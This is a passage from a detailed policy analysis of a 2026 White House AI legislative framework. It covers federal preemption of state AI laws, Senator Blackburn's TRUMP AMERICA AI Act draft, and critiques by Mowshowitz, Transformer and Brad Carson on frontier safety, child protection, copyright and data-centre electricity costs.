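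Mowshowitz accepted that a patchwork of conflicting state laws could do real damage if states enforced them in ways that held back AI. But he thought Congress could wait until that happened and then override the laws that caused it. LawAI, a legal think tank, similarly recommended in late 2025 that Congress preempt fairly narrow categories of state law over several years, in response to problems as they arose.

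Mowshowitz does not think governments can be equally patient with very advanced AI. A bad state law on hiring costs businesses money until someone repeals it. If a company builds a system that nobody can control, people may have no chance to notice the mistake and correct it. So he would bargain over most state laws but insist on keeping rules for frontier models. Someone who thinks loss of control is unlikely, or that governments would have plenty of warning, has less reason to insist on that exception.

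The requirement that a bill be well written and implemented is also harder to meet than it sounds. In November, Mowshowitz had warned that officials might ignore federal rules once states could no longer regulate AI, and that Congress would find it very difficult to update those rules. He wanted rules that would work even if officials didn't want to enforce them.

### Does "undue burdens" cover almost every state AI law?

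Mowshowitz interpreted the request to preempt state laws that impose "undue burdens" as covering, in practice, all state AI laws with a few rare and harmless exceptions. This is broader than what the text says. The White House says states should be able to enforce general bans on child abuse material even when AI generated it, and many of the AI laws states have passed are of this kind. Rules for a state's own use of AI would also survive.

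State laws on AI in political advertising are more vulnerable to preemption. A campaign can usually run a misleading advertisement made without AI, so a state that requires labels only on AI-made advertisements burdens an otherwise lawful activity. Whether Congress could let that law stand would depend on the meaning of "unduly".

The best reply to Mowshowitz starts from the word "undue". It implies that some burdens are acceptable, and Crossan and colleagues accordingly describe the proposal as "targeted federal preemption". Neil Chilson, a policy analyst who supported the framework, had made a similar argument in December. In a comment that Mowshowitz quoted in *AI 147 Flash Forward*, Chilson said the December order refuted the charge of "a total federal takeover" by telling its drafters to leave certain subjects alone.

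The White House had also softened its position on California. The draft order criticised SB 53, but the final version named only Colorado's law. According to Mowshowitz, Sacks had said SB 53 would be acceptable as a national standard. This makes it harder to accept Mowshowitz's claim in March that the framework was "largely an attempt to kill SB 53 and the RAISE Act". The framework would probably have displaced much of both laws, but that doesn't prove that displacing them was its main purpose.

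The way officials had talked supports his broad reading. If Sacks believed that existing law already protected everything important, he would see almost any additional state law on AI as unnecessary, and its burden as therefore undue. The reading was a reasonable prediction of what the White House would ask for in negotiations.

Mowshowitz's central objection doesn't depend on how Congress defines "undue." The White House said states should not be permitted to regulate AI development, with no qualification about burdens. Even a very light duty on developers would still regulate development. Congress could therefore define "undue" narrowly, spare most state AI laws and still remove the ones he cared about most.

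### Is it fair to fault an outline for what it leaves out?

The four-page framework can't contain everything a bill would. In *Guardrails, Not Roadblocks*, Marar (2026) supported the aim of a single national approach but found the framework "thin on details". CSET, in *A new framework to create alignment on national AI legislation*, saw the framework as the opening move in a negotiation and thought Congress was unlikely to pass it unchanged.

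If that is right, the White House may have left out frontier safety rules because it expected to bargain over them. In late 2025 Republicans needed seven Democratic senators to overcome a filibuster, according to LawAI's *AI Preemption and “Generally Applicable” Laws*, and could get them only by offering a deal. If the administration planned to trade safety rules for those votes, including the rules from the start would have weakened its bargaining position.

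But the White House was specific about other subjects. It gave Congress an example of how to check children's ages and discussed antitrust liability for artists who bargain with AI companies, so leaving out any safety duty for frontier developers looks more like a choice than a result of limited space.

Mowshowitz overstates the point when he writes that the framework "actively rules out" a way to deal with frontier risks, since Congress could still give an existing agency safety duties to enforce. More accurately, the White House proposed no such duties and made them harder to add. But the charge of unfairness is weaker because he treated the text as an opening offer and named the change that might have made it acceptable, as negotiators normally do.

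Later events support both sides. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, judged a draft bill, the Great American AI Act, to be the best federal proposal on frontier safety so far, but "net-negative as written" because of its sweeping preemption. So a bill could add what the outline lacked. But Bullock dates the administration's change of attitude to April, when Anthropic announced its Mythos model and its unprecedented hacking abilities. Before then, in Bullock's account, the White House had spent months dismissing national security risks from AI and had dealt with the subject mainly by trying to preempt state safety laws.

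## Was the framework meant to divide AI's critics along party lines?

Mowshowitz treated the framework as an offer and asked whether it was good enough, while the newsletter Transformer focused on whom the White House wanted to win over. Transformer argued that the framework "appears designed to drive a partisan wedge" into a loose coalition of people worried about AI. In its account, the White House addressed subjects that matter most to Republican voters, such as child safety and data centres, and ignored the concerns of the coalition's other members. Many Democrats want rules against algorithmic bias, which occurs when an automated system treats some groups unfairly, for instance by rejecting more of their job applications. Safety groups worry about biological weapons and loss of control, and politicians in both parties have raised the threat of mass job losses. According to Transformer,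 the White House left out all of these concerns.

The argument combines three claims: that the framework favoured one party's concerns, that the White House did this to split its critics, and that the critics did split. Each needs its own evidence, because a one-sided framework can come from ordinary party politics, and a deliberate attempt to divide critics can fail.

### The coalition

Transformer did not list the coalition's members, but many had publicly taken part in the 2025 fights over preemption. They included safety groups, parents' organisations, musicians and authors, religious conservatives, and state officials from both parties. Most objected to Congress taking power from the states without setting strong federal rules. Lennett (2026) reports in *Trump and GOP Lawmakers Push for New National AI Legislation* that Marsha Blackburn, the Tennessee Republican who helped defeat the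 2025 moratorium, had argued that Congress should first pass laws such as the Kids Online Safety Act. That bill would require online platforms to take reasonable care to prevent harm to minors.

Some Republican state lawmakers were still resisting in March 2026. Lennett reports that more than 50 of them wrote to Trump early that month, saying they were "deeply concerned" about the administration's efforts to interfere with state AI legislation. In February the administration had written to the Republican leader of the Utah Senate to oppose a bill that would have made AI developers publish plans for public safety and child protection. The bill resembled California's SB 53, so interest in such rules extended beyond states run by Democrats.

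The coalition's members disagree about many other issues. Many Democrats want states to combat algorithmic discrimination, while Mike Davis, who runs the Article III Project, a conservative advocacy group, says such rules force AI systems to give false answers. Because of these differences, Congress could split the coalition by combining preemption with child safety rules that satisfied conservative parents' groups. Safety groups might then have to defend SB 53 with mostly Democratic help.

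### Blackburn's draft bill

On 18 March, two days before the framework came out, Blackburn released a 291-page discussion draft of her own bill, the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act, which she had not yet formally introduced. Roll Call's *AI draft bill would revamp online landscape* (2026) shows that much of it came from other senators, including several Democrats. Dick Durbin supplied a measure on liability for defective AI systems, Chris Coons one on copies of people's voices and likenesses, and Maria Cantwell one on labelling AI-generated content. Josh Hawley, a Republican, contributed several more, including a requirement that publicly traded companies and federal agencies report every quarter on hiring and layoffs related to AI. Blackburn added audits for political bias, a conservative priority.

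Her draft would place a duty of care on chatbot developers, requiring them to take reasonable measures to prevent foreseeable harm to users. The Federal Trade Commission would write minimum safeguards. Separately, individuals, the US attorney general and state attorneys general could sue developers over defective AI systems for losses ranging from property damage to psychological harm, according to Latham & Watkins' *Trump Administration Takes Major Steps Toward Comprehensive Federal AI Regulation* (2026).

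Blackburn also wanted to repeal Section 230, part of a 1996 communications law that shields online platforms from most civil liability for what their users post. The repeal would take effect two years after the bill became law. Transformer pointed out that the White House had left Section 230 alone, although politicians in both parties criticise it. It added that Part VII would give AI developers a similar shield against liability for their users' conduct. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation called the framework "230 on testosterone".

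Senator Marsha Blackburn had changed her plans for frontier models since December. The December 2025 version of her office's *TRUMP AMERICA AI Act Section-by-Section* describes duties for large developers much like those in SB 53, including regular reports to the Department of Homeland Security. In exchange, Congress would override state rules on the same subject. Her office's March summary lists neither the duties nor the override. Transformer said her March bill included reporting duties like those in SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, but that description fits the December outline better.

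The March draft did keep a federal testing programme, which was in one respect stricter than either state law. The Department of Energy would evaluate advanced systems for dangers such as loss of control and use as weapons. Developers who trained a system above California's computing threshold would have to take part, according to Fox Rothschild's *TRUMP AMERICA AI Act Bill Sets Direction for Future US AI Regulation* (2026). They could not release the system until they had met the programme's requirements. Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026) puts the fine for failing to take part at $1 million a day or more. SB 53 caps fines at $1 million per violation.

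Blackburn's bill would also restrict state law much less than the White House framework, although its full name refers to eliminating "Regulatory Interstate Chaos". CSET reads the draft as overriding state AI laws only where they conflict with the bill's protections. States could protect children more strongly than the federal rules do, and Barnes & Thornburg warned companies not to assume they could retire their state compliance programmes. On CSET's reading, SB 53 would probably survive, since a company can publish a safety plan in California and also submit its model to the Department of Energy.

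### Was the framework a reply to Blackburn?

Transformer thought the two-day gap was probably deliberate. It wrote that the framework seemed "intended to streamline Republican messaging on AI regulation" and to counter Blackburn's bill. The White House opposed her on several points. She wanted new grounds for suing developers, while the White House warned against "open-ended liability". Her bill would have declared that training AI on copyrighted work without permission is not fair use, a question the White House wanted Congress to leave to the courts. Four sources also told Transformer that Ted Cruz, not Blackburn, would lead the push for a bill based on the framework.

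The timing is weaker evidence than it looks. Trump ordered the recommendations in December, and Blackburn published her outline eight days later, on 19 December, according to the Office of Senator Marsha Blackburn's *Blackburn Unveils National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The White House therefore had three months to study her ideas. AI & Tech Brief's *Cantwell signals openness on AI framework* (2026) says the White House text was reported to be "around the corner" about a week before its release. Blackburn may have hurried to publish first, which would also explain the two-day gap.

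She also said the president had asked her "to take a shot at drafting this", as a starting point for discussion. If so, her draft began as a contribution to the president's plan, not a challenge to it. But when Roll Call asked the White House about the 291-page bill, which has the president's name in its title, a spokesperson responded coolly, mentioning "productive conversations with legislators" without addressing the draft directly.

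After the framework came out, Blackburn said she looked forward to working with colleagues "to codify the President's agenda", and she kept promoting her own draft as the way to do it. On 22 April, she said in *Blackburn Announces Growing Momentum for TRUMP AMERICA AI Act* (Office of Senator Marsha Blackburn, 2026) that the draft would achieve the goals in Trump's framework. Her office counted six goals and left out preemption, as the White House's own announcement had.

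Blackburn's opponents cited the framework too. In *The TRUMP AMERICA AI Act Is a Disaster* (2026), the Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning technology think tank, found "significant tension" between her draft and the framework. The foundation supported government testing of frontier models, but only by voluntary agreement. Blackburn's draft would let the Department of Energy demand a model's weights before release, and the foundation pointed to the department's record of security breaches, including the 2020 SolarWinds attack by Russian intelligence. A safety advocate could accept that objection to handing over weights and still want mandatory testing.

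Transformer was right that the framework competed with Blackburn's draft. It is much less certain that the White House wrote or timed the framework for that purpose.

### Whose concerns did the White House address?

Transformer's claim that the framework favoured Republican concerns is mostly right, but its examples are not the best ones. Child safety and electricity bills worry Democrats too. Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, welcomed the White House's proposals on both in a statement from his office, *Gottheimer Statement on White House AI Framework* (2026). AI & Tech Brief noted that progressives were campaigning hard against data centres. The framework's section on censorship has a clearer partisan origin, since CSET connects it with the administration's earlier complaints about ideological bias in AI. The White House also proposed nothing against discrimination by race, sex or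 disability, although Democrats had made fighting it a priority.

Transformer also slightly overstated two of the omissions. The White House did ask Congress to expand federal studies of how AI changes workers' tasks, and its recommendation on national security agencies could cover biological weapons. Neither proposal would do much for someone worried about jobs or biological weapons. The studies would not protect workers' jobs, and Blackburn's draft went further by requiring employers to disclose their AI layoffs.

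The White House also ignored some Republican concerns, which is a more serious problem for the partisan reading. Besides Section 230, Transformer itself noted that the framework included no limits on exporting advanced chips to China, an issue on which several Republicans in Congress had openly disagreed with the White House. The framework also omitted Hawley's proposals on layoffs and on liability for AI systems. The White House therefore favoured Republicans who wanted light regulation over those, like Blackburn and Hawley, who wanted to impose new duties on technology companies.

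### Did the White House intend to split its critics?

The approaching midterm elections are the best reason to suspect a political purpose. Transformer wrote that the administration was under pressure to pass a law before November, because Democrats were expected to win at least one chamber of Congress. When the White House announced the framework, it acknowledged that some Americans were uneasy about AI's effect on "their children's wellbeing or their monthly electricity bill". It plainly chose what to emphasise with voters' worries in mind.

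The framework's topics also followed a formula that conservatives were already using. Lennett credits Davis with the "4 Cs" of children, creators, conservatives and communities, and Blackburn organised her draft around them. Sacks replaced conservatives with censorship, and Axios reported that the framework's main subjects matched his version. The formula gave Republicans who had opposed preemption in 2025 some reasons to accept it in 2026.

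This is evidence that the White House wanted to unite its party. It is weaker evidence of a plan to divide the coalition, because a White House that cared only about Republican unity would have chosen much the same topics. Uniting the party would still have helped divide the coalition, since each Republican critic who returned to the party's position would have left the remaining critics more Democratic.

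A bill based on the framework would need Democratic votes in the Senate, which makes it less likely that the framework was meant to alienate the party. Haslett and Miller (2026) reported in *White House releases AI policy blueprint for Congress* that John Thune, the Republican majority leader, had suggested earlier in March that adding the Kids Online Safety Act to an AI package could attract Democrats. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, described preemption as a matter of give-and-take, according to Bregman and Mendelsohn (2026) in *Prepping For White House's Proposed AI Framework*. He confirmed to Axios that the goal was to get a bill to the president that year.

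CSET's view of the framework as an opening move in a negotiation fits these facts well. CSET suggested that the White House may have put children first to acknowledge how much both parties cared about the subject, or to make preemption easier to accept by leading with popular proposals. It also thought that the workforce studies and the recommendation on national security agencies could win support from both parties. Including them would be an odd choice if the White House was trying to drive Democrats away.

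Another, simpler explanation is that the White House wanted to spare technology companies the costs of the measures it left out, which include bias rules, safety duties for frontier developers, new liability and chip export controls. Kraus concluded that a law written exactly to the framework would be "highly industry-friendly". This would explain why both Republican and Democratic priorities are missing, which a plan to favour Republican voters would not.

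None of this rules out a deliberate attempt to divide AI's critics. The White House could have wanted a law and, failing that, a popular position on children and electricity bills to campaign on. But Transformer inferred the motive from the framework's content and timing, and hedged with "appears" and "seems". Its account doesn't cite any official describing such a plan.

### Did the critics split?

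Congress did not divide neatly along party lines that spring. Senator Edward Markey of Massachusetts rejected the framework outright and accused Trump of repaying "Big Tech's campaign donations" (Office of Senator Edward Markey, *Senator Markey Statement on Trump Executive Order*, 2026). Other Democrats were less hostile. Senator Mark Warner credited the White House with "some steps in the right direction" but found little substance in the framework (Office of Senator Mark Warner, *Warner Statement on the White House's AI Legislative Framework*, 2026). Gottheimer called it a "half-measure" and complained that it lacked protections around the safety of AI models and agents, a concern the safety groups shared.

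Cantwell's response mattered most, because she was the Commerce Committee's senior Democrat and had led her party's negotiations on preemption in 2025. In a statement published by AI & Tech Brief on 27 March, she said the White House had identified "key areas to address" and that she was committed to developing a federal standard. She had met Kratsios several weeks earlier. She did not endorse any of the White House's proposals, and she said a good standard would include assurance that AI would not endanger national security. Her statement shows that she was willing to negotiate, but not that she would accept preemption.

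House Democratic leaders were more sceptical. In a mid-April review of the reactions, Bregman and Mendelsohn found that Democrats disagreed with the White House most sharply over preemption, and that a group of House Democrats and Senator Brian Schatz of Hawaii had introduced a bill to forbid it. The review also suggested that Democrats might prefer to wait until after the midterms, when they expected to have more power. Waiting for that reason would be partisan, but Democrats could have chosen to do so whatever the White House wrote.

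The framework had won over the House leadership, but Republicans who disliked preemption in 2025 still had the same objection. Hawley signalled that he would resist a broad override of state safeguards, although he supported stronger federal rules on child safety. Thune said many Republican senators worried about "trampling state's rights".

The list of supporters that Blackburn's office published on 22 April is the most direct evidence about the coalition. It included four groups concerned with advanced AI (Americans for Responsible Innovation, Encode AI, the Alliance for Secure AI and the AI Policy Network) alongside Davis's Article III Project, Concerned Women for America, the Authors Guild, the recording industry's trade association and parents who had lost children to online harms. If the White House had hoped to separate conservatives and parents from safety groups, it had not succeeded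 a month after the framework came out.

Endorsements are limited evidence of unity, because Blackburn's office chose the quotations and some were careful. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI called the draft's provisions "a strong starting point for bipartisan negotiation", while Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI praised Blackburn for taking national security seriously without endorsing each part of the bill. Supporters could also back the draft without opposing the framework, since Blackburn said the two had the same goals.

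None of the named supporters is a civil rights organisation, even though algorithmic bias was the first Democratic concern Transformer mentioned. Blackburn's draft may explain this absence better than the framework does. Her December outline would have required audits for discrimination based on "protected characteristics, including political affiliation", but by March her office's summary mentioned only political affiliation.

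AI & Tech Brief saw signs of a different division, between progressives who wanted safety rules for frontier models and moderate Democrats who might favour regulatory certainty for businesses. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that three Republicans and three Democrats released a draft bill in June that would preempt state laws on AI development for three years.

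## Did the framework break a promise to children, artists and communities?

Brad Carson, the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), argued that President Trump had promised in the December order to protect parents, musicians and people living near data centres, and then broken that promise in the framework. The White House could win these groups over only by offering them something of value, and Carson said it had not done so.

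### Carson and his two organisations

Carson represented part of Oklahoma in Congress as a Democrat from 2001 to 2005. He later held senior posts at the Pentagon and ran the University of Tulsa. He and Eric Gastfriend, a technology entrepreneur, founded Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) in late 2023. ARI's *Steering AI Policy in the Right Direction* lists current harms, national security and emerging risks among the group's concerns. The group says it takes no money from for-profit corporations.

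Carson also co-founded the nonprofit Public First Action with Chris Stewart, a former Republican congressman from Utah. The group has three associated political action committees, which raise and spend money on elections. One supports Republicans, one supports Democrats and the third is bipartisan. By the end of June 2026 the organisation had raised more than $80 million, including $20 million from Anthropic, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). ARI's rule against corporate money therefore does not cover all of Carson's political work.

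### What Trump promised in December

In the first section of the December order, Trump called for a national policy under which "children are protected, censorship is prevented, copyrights are respected, and communities are safeguarded". Carson saw this as a political concession. Congress had twice refused to override state AI laws, after strong opposition from child safety advocates, artists and state lawmakers.

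Section 8 of the order, as printed in the Federal Register, is more precise. There Trump told the officials drafting the framework not to propose preempting otherwise lawful state AI laws on:

- child safety;
- AI computing and data centre infrastructure, except for generally applicable permitting reforms;
- a state government's own purchase and use of AI;
- other topics that the administration might add later.

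Trump therefore promised more to some groups than to others. Children would have federal protection, and states could keep their own child safety laws. For communities, states could also keep their laws on data centres. Artists had only the general statement about copyright, which Section 8 does not mention. Nobody could sue over a breach, because the order creates no enforceable rights against the government.

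### ARI's two responses

In ARI's first-day statement, which MacKenzie published, Carson compared the framework with the early years of social media. He said it gave technology companies "another chance" to release harmful products without accountability. He was most disturbed that the White House wanted both to ban state AI laws and to discourage Congress from creating new liability for harm to children.

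The same statement accused the White House of shielding AI companies from liability under both state and federal law. That accusation goes too far, because the clause on third parties restricts only the states and the White House did not ask Congress to repeal any existing federal liability. However, its regulatory sandboxes could relax some federal rules.

Carson set out a fuller argument on 3 April in *How the AI Framework Breaks Trump's Promise to Kids, Artists and Communities* (2026), an opinion piece for Tech Policy Press. He argued that children would lose state protections and gain little from Congress, that artists would have to fight rich companies in court, and that households would still pay for much of the data centre boom. He did not discuss the promise on censorship, the subject on which Mowshowitz had praised the White House.

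### Federal protection for children

Carson's first complaint was that the White House did not endorse a duty of care. Under the proposed Kids Online Safety Act, platforms could be liable for neglecting this duty, which would cover harms such as sexual exploitation, self-harm content and addictive design. When a House committee took up a version of the bill without the duty earlier in 2026, dozens of advocacy groups opposed it.

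Carson interpreted the White House's warning against "open-ended liability" as opposition to a duty of care, which is a fair reading. Such a duty does not tell a company exactly what to build. A court may decide whether the company did enough only after a child has been harmed, and the White House wanted to avoid that uncertainty. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told The Daily Signal, a conservative news outlet, that Congress should set "specific standards and not ones that are ambiguous". A chatbot company can easily tell whether it has complied with a rule to refer suicidal users to a crisis line. Unlike such a rule, though, a duty of care could address dangers that lawmakers did not anticipate.

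Carson was wrong to say that the White House's section on children focuses on protections Congress should not pass. Only one of its seven recommendations is about what Congress should not pass. He also left out the recommendation that Congress require AI services to have features that reduce the risk of sexual exploitation and self-harm. This requirement could be substantial, depending on which features Congress chose.

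The other recommendations rely heavily on parents, who would get controls over privacy, screen time and content. The Daily Signal reported that internal research at Meta had found parental supervision and controls made little difference to children's use of social media. According to an internal TikTok document, families don't use such controls. The White House also wanted Congress to confirm that existing child privacy protections apply to AI. But the main federal privacy law for children covers only those under 13, so that confirmation alone would not help a 15-year-old who confides in a chatbot.

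The Foundation for American Innovation's *The White House AI Framework Represents Real Progress* (2026) is more favourable. It argues that age checks are among the hardest rules to implement state by state, and that a national approach could improve parental controls everywhere and make the rules easier to enforce. It makes the same case for limits on using children's data to train models, since the internet crosses state borders. These are good reasons for federal rules on age checks and data, but they don't show that Congress should stop states from adding protections against other harms.

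### What is a "generally applicable" law?

Carson's second complaint about child safety was that the White House would preserve only "generally applicable" state laws. Read narrowly, in its usual legal sense, that phrase would not cover a law written specifically for AI chatbots. Child safety experts told The Daily Signal they feared that a state law might lose protection just for mentioning data or algorithms.

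A broader reading relies on Part VII, where the White House says states may enforce laws of general applicability "including particular laws to protect children". The word "particular" could cover laws that address a specific danger to children, such as chatbots. The Foundation for American Innovation seems to read the text this way, because it credits the White House with meeting a conservative demand to preserve a state role in "AI laws aimed at protecting children".

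The narrow reading fits the text better. Part I uses the phrase "generally applicable" again, and its only example is a ban on child sexual abuse material. David Sacks, the White House AI adviser, had used the phrase similarly before the framework came out. In a post quoted by The Daily Signal, he gave the example of state laws that require online platforms, whether or not they use AI, to protect children from predators and sexual material.

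If the narrow reading is right, the White House offered less than Trump had promised, a conflict Kraus also noticed. Section 8 of the order covers "State AI laws" on child safety, so a law could mention AI and still be protected. For example, HB 438, a bill then moving through the Utah legislature, would prohibit chatbots from encouraging suicide and require them to get consent before using a minor's data. Trump's instructions meant the White House should have left such a law alone, but the law would have no guaranteed protection under the narrow reading.

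But Congress would not necessarily override every law outside the exception. The White House asked it to preempt laws that impose "undue burdens" or do one of the three things it wanted to forbid, so a modest rule about chatbots and self-harm might survive. Carson therefore overstated the effect when he wrote that the White House would ban all child protection laws that were not generally applicable. He could more accurately have complained that Trump had promised to protect these laws, and that the White House now made their survival depend on the word "undue", which it had not defined.

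### Testing aircraft before take-off

Carson thought the greatest danger was that states could act only after a product had hurt someone. He wrote that a state could punish people for sharing child abuse images but could not check a model's training data for them before its release. He compared this to letting families sue an airline after a crash while forbidding anyone to test the plane before take-off.

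The problem comes mainly from the separate request that Congress stop states from regulating AI development, rather than from the "generally applicable" wording he blamed. A state that inspected training data would be regulating development, even if its only purpose was to protect children. The conflict would remain even if Congress adopted the broader reading of the exception.

The comparison with aircraft also has two problems. The White House proposed to stop states from requiring companies to test their models, not to stop companies from testing them. And the federal government certifies aircraft in the United States, so a manufacturer does not need a separate safety certificate from each state. The comparison is a good argument for federal testing, which the White House did not propose, but a weaker one for letting each state set its own tests.

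### The fights in Utah and Florida

Carson wrote that the White House had already resisted child safety proposals "from Utah to Florida", so a framework that overrode them was the logical next step. The Utah and Florida cases provide different kinds of evidence.

In February, the White House opposed Utah's HB 286, sponsored by Republican Representative Doug Fiefia. The bill would have required safety and child protection plans, made developers of frontier models report safety incidents to the state's AI office, protected whistleblowers and allowed civil penalties of up to $3 million, according to Deseret News (2026). In a letter to state Senate Majority Leader Kirk Cullimore, the White House said it was "categorically opposed" to the "unfixable" bill. Axios' *White House pressures Utah lawmaker to kill AI transparency bill* (2026) reported that officials had also urged Fiefia in several conversations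 to drop the bill, without suggesting changes that might make it acceptable.

Utah Public Radio (2026) reported that the Utah House set the bill aside and never held a final vote. Melissa McKay, a child safety campaigner, blamed the White House memo in Axios' *White House puts red state AI laws under scrutiny* (2026), but House Speaker Mike Schultz told Deseret News that the bill "went well beyond protecting kids". Cullimore objected that it tried to shape a general technology instead of regulating a particular product. They backed HB 438, Fiefia's narrower chatbot bill.

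ARI had responded to the Utah letter in February with MacKenzie's *White House Pressures Utah to Drop Kids AI Safety Bill*, in which Carson accused Sacks of paying "lip service" to protecting children. Nine parents whose children had died or suffered harm after extended use of AI-driven platforms asked state leaders to reconsider HB 286. But the bill, like SB 53, placed duties on frontier developers that went well beyond child safety. The White House's opposition shows that adding a child protection plan to such a bill would not stop the White House from opposing it, but it is weaker evidence of how the White House would treat a law that dealt only with children.

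Florida's bill was closer to that kind of law. Governor Ron DeSantis's proposed AI Bill of Rights would have given parents control over their children's use of chatbots and barred state offices from using Chinese AI tools. The state Senate passed it 35 to 2 in early March, according to WUSF (2026). House Speaker Daniel Perez refused to bring it to a vote, and it died on 13 March, according to the Florida Senate.

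It is harder to show that the White House caused this defeat. The Daily Signal reported in February that officials had contacted Perez and Perez's staff about opposing the bill, but its sources were anonymous. One source close to the House leadership said Perez had opposed the bill before hearing from the White House. A White House official replied that the administration supported AI regulation to protect minors and called any reporting to the contrary "fatally flawed".

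DeSantis tried again at a special session in April. The Senate passed the bill almost unanimously, but Perez again declined to take it up, as Mitchell (2026) reported in *Florida Speaker Kills DeSantis AI Safeguards Bill*. The political action committee Leading the Future, which Mitchell links to the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, had endorsed Perez the previous week. Mitchell also reported similar White House pressure against child safety bills in Missouri and Tennessee.

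This lobbying did not break Section 8, which limited what the White House could ask Congress to preempt but did not stop officials from opposing state bills. But the lobbying indicates how officials understood the promise. According to Bloomberg Government's *AI Bills Stall in GOP States Despite Lingering Safety Concerns*, White House officials supported protections for children but argued that the rules should ultimately come from Washington. That position is hard to reconcile with an instruction to leave state AI laws on child safety in place.

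### What artists would get

Carson argued that leaving the dispute over training to the courts looks neutral but puts artists at a disadvantage. An illustrator who wants payment might have to sue a company with far more money, and earlier court rulings on new technology had often gone against creators.

Delay and legal costs favour the companies. But keeping Congress out of the dispute also helps artists, because Congress could otherwise declare training lawful and end their claims. Kraus thinks the White House's refusal to do this may be the biggest threat to the AI industry in the text. Carson overstated the position when he wrote that the White House had made clear that copyrighted works should be broadly available for training. The White House gave its opinion, acknowledged that others disagreed and left the question open.

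He did not mention the two proposals meant to help creators. The first would let them bargain collectively with AI companies. Antitrust law restricts competitors from fixing prices together, so novelists who agreed on a price for their books might normally violate it, and the White House suggested an exemption. This exemption would protect the novelists, although Transformer listed it among the caveats that protect AI companies.

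The exemption might still be worth little, because it would help artists collect payment without giving them a right to it. The White House said Congress should not decide "when or whether such licensing is required". If the courts ruled that training needs no permission, an AI company could refuse to negotiate and use the books anyway. If they ruled that it does, the novelists would have a strong position and a legal way to use it together.

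The second proposal, on AI copies of a person's voice or likeness, does not depend on the dispute over training. A singer could use it against someone who sold recordings in a clone of the singer's voice, even if the cloning tool's maker had trained it lawfully. The White House wanted exceptions for parody, satire and news reporting. Kraus points out that these are the only two proposals the framework says Congress "should consider"; it says Congress "should" carry out the others.

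The White House did not clearly break Trump's promise on copyright. Carson showed that artists had received little help, but Trump had never promised them much, and a government can respect copyright while waiting for judges to decide what it requires.

### Who pays for the data centres?

The White House's proposal to protect households from higher electricity bills builds on the Ratepayer Protection Pledge. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI signed the pledge on 4 March, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances Energy Affordability with the Ratepayer Protection Pledge* (2026). Carson objected that the commitments were non-binding and that letting companies build or buy their own power addressed only a fraction of the costs.

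The pledge covers more than Carson implied. In the White House's *Ratepayer Protection Pledge* (2026), companies also promise to pay for the power lines and network upgrades their data centres require, even if they never use the electricity. Otherwise, if a company cancelled a data centre after a utility had built a line for it, other customers could have to pay for the line over decades.

Two large costs are still difficult to cover, and one comes from electricity markets. PJM, which runs the grid in 13 states and Washington, D.C., holds auctions to pay power plants for being available when demand is high. Data centres increase demand faster than companies can build plants, so the auction price rises and all customers pay more. A data centre that opens two years before its owner's new power plant would help push up the price even if the owner kept the pledge.

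The standard price households around Chicago pay for electricity supply rose by about 3 cents per kilowatt-hour in June 2025, mainly because of a PJM auction. The Regulatory Assistance Project, an energy policy organisation, estimates that the increase costs most households roughly $100 to $200 a year. It attributes the rise partly to data centres, but also to slow permits and changes to PJM's rules, which had held back supply.

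The other cost is regional transmission. A long-distance power line serves many customers, so it may be hard to say how much of it one data centre "requires". In most places, customers share the cost. Ari Peskoe, an electricity law specialist at Harvard, told the Salata Institute in *The data center boom is colliding with the grid's hardest problems* (2026) that utilities, particularly in the East, oppose changing this arrangement. Peskoe also noted that utilities propose the rates and regulators approve them, so a technology company's promise has no effect until both have acted.

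State regulators can make such promises binding. Virginia now requires very large electricity users to sign contracts for at least 14 years and pay at least 85% of the contracted cost of transmission and distribution, even if they use less than planned. In *The pledge to protect ratepayers from AI data center costs needs enforcement*, Klaus and MacCarthy (2026) think the pledge could solve the main problems if other states wrote similar rules. The Brookings Institution, which published the article, receives donations from four of the companies that signed the pledge. In Ohio, one utility's forecast of data centre demand fell from about 30 gigawatts to 13 after regulators approved stricter terms, probably because speculative projects withdrew.

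The White House has since expanded the pledge, and its *Ratepayer Protection Pledge* page now reports more than 300 participating organisations, including utilities. But Latitude Media reported in July that the pledge was still unenforceable. That month a House committee approved a bill that would require state regulators to consider making data centres pay the costs they create, but would not require them to adopt such a rule.

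The Foundation for American Innovation was more optimistic. It supported the White House's request for faster permits so that data centres could generate power on site, which would reduce their demand on the public grid. Data centres that can adjust when they use power might lower local bills by evening out demand and helping to pay for transmission. These benefits would depend on how companies run their data centres and how regulators divide the costs.

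Carson missed a better argument that the White House had broken its promise to communities. In Section 8, Trump protected state laws on data centre infrastructure in general, apart from permitting reforms. In the framework, the White House protected only zoning laws and other state powers over where AI infrastructure goes. A state law limiting how much water a data centre could use might therefore be protected under Section 8 but not under the framework. Kraus suggests the White House could try to treat such laws as regulation of AI development, which could open them to preemption.

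### "For decades"

Carson ended by warning that the framework would "tie the hands of lawmakers for decades" and prevent federal oversight. The White House did not set an end date for preemption, while the moratorium the House passed in 2025 would have lasted ten years. If Congress enacted a permanent ban and did not revisit it, states might have to wait decades. Section 230, the liability shield for online platforms, has lasted thirty years.

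But that is a prediction about Congress, and a later Congress could repeal the ban or add federal rules, even without creating a new AI regulator. Carson was also wrong to say companies would face "no accountability", because the White House wanted to keep general state laws, including those against fraud.

### Why ARI argued from present harms

Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, recommended $3 million for ARI under a programme on potential risks from advanced AI. Carson has spoken about loss of control and about misaligned AI, meaning systems that pursue goals their makers did not intend. But he did not mention either danger, biological weapons or SB 53 in the opinion piece.

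Carson wrote about children, copyright and communities partly because he was testing a promise about them. ARI had also never limited itself to future dangers.

Carson had given another reason in January, in Roll Call's *Brad Carson's latest role puts him in the fight over AI* (2026). He said present harms, such as discrimination and students' overreliance on AI, were closely related to the decline of democracy and of people's ability to think clearly about the future. Weaker institutions would then be less able to deal with misaligned AI, so work on present harms would also prepare society for later ones.

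Carson also expected voters' worries, especially about jobs and children's safety, to push Congress towards regulating AI. That gives an advocate a practical reason to emphasise those subjects, though he did not say this shaped his article.

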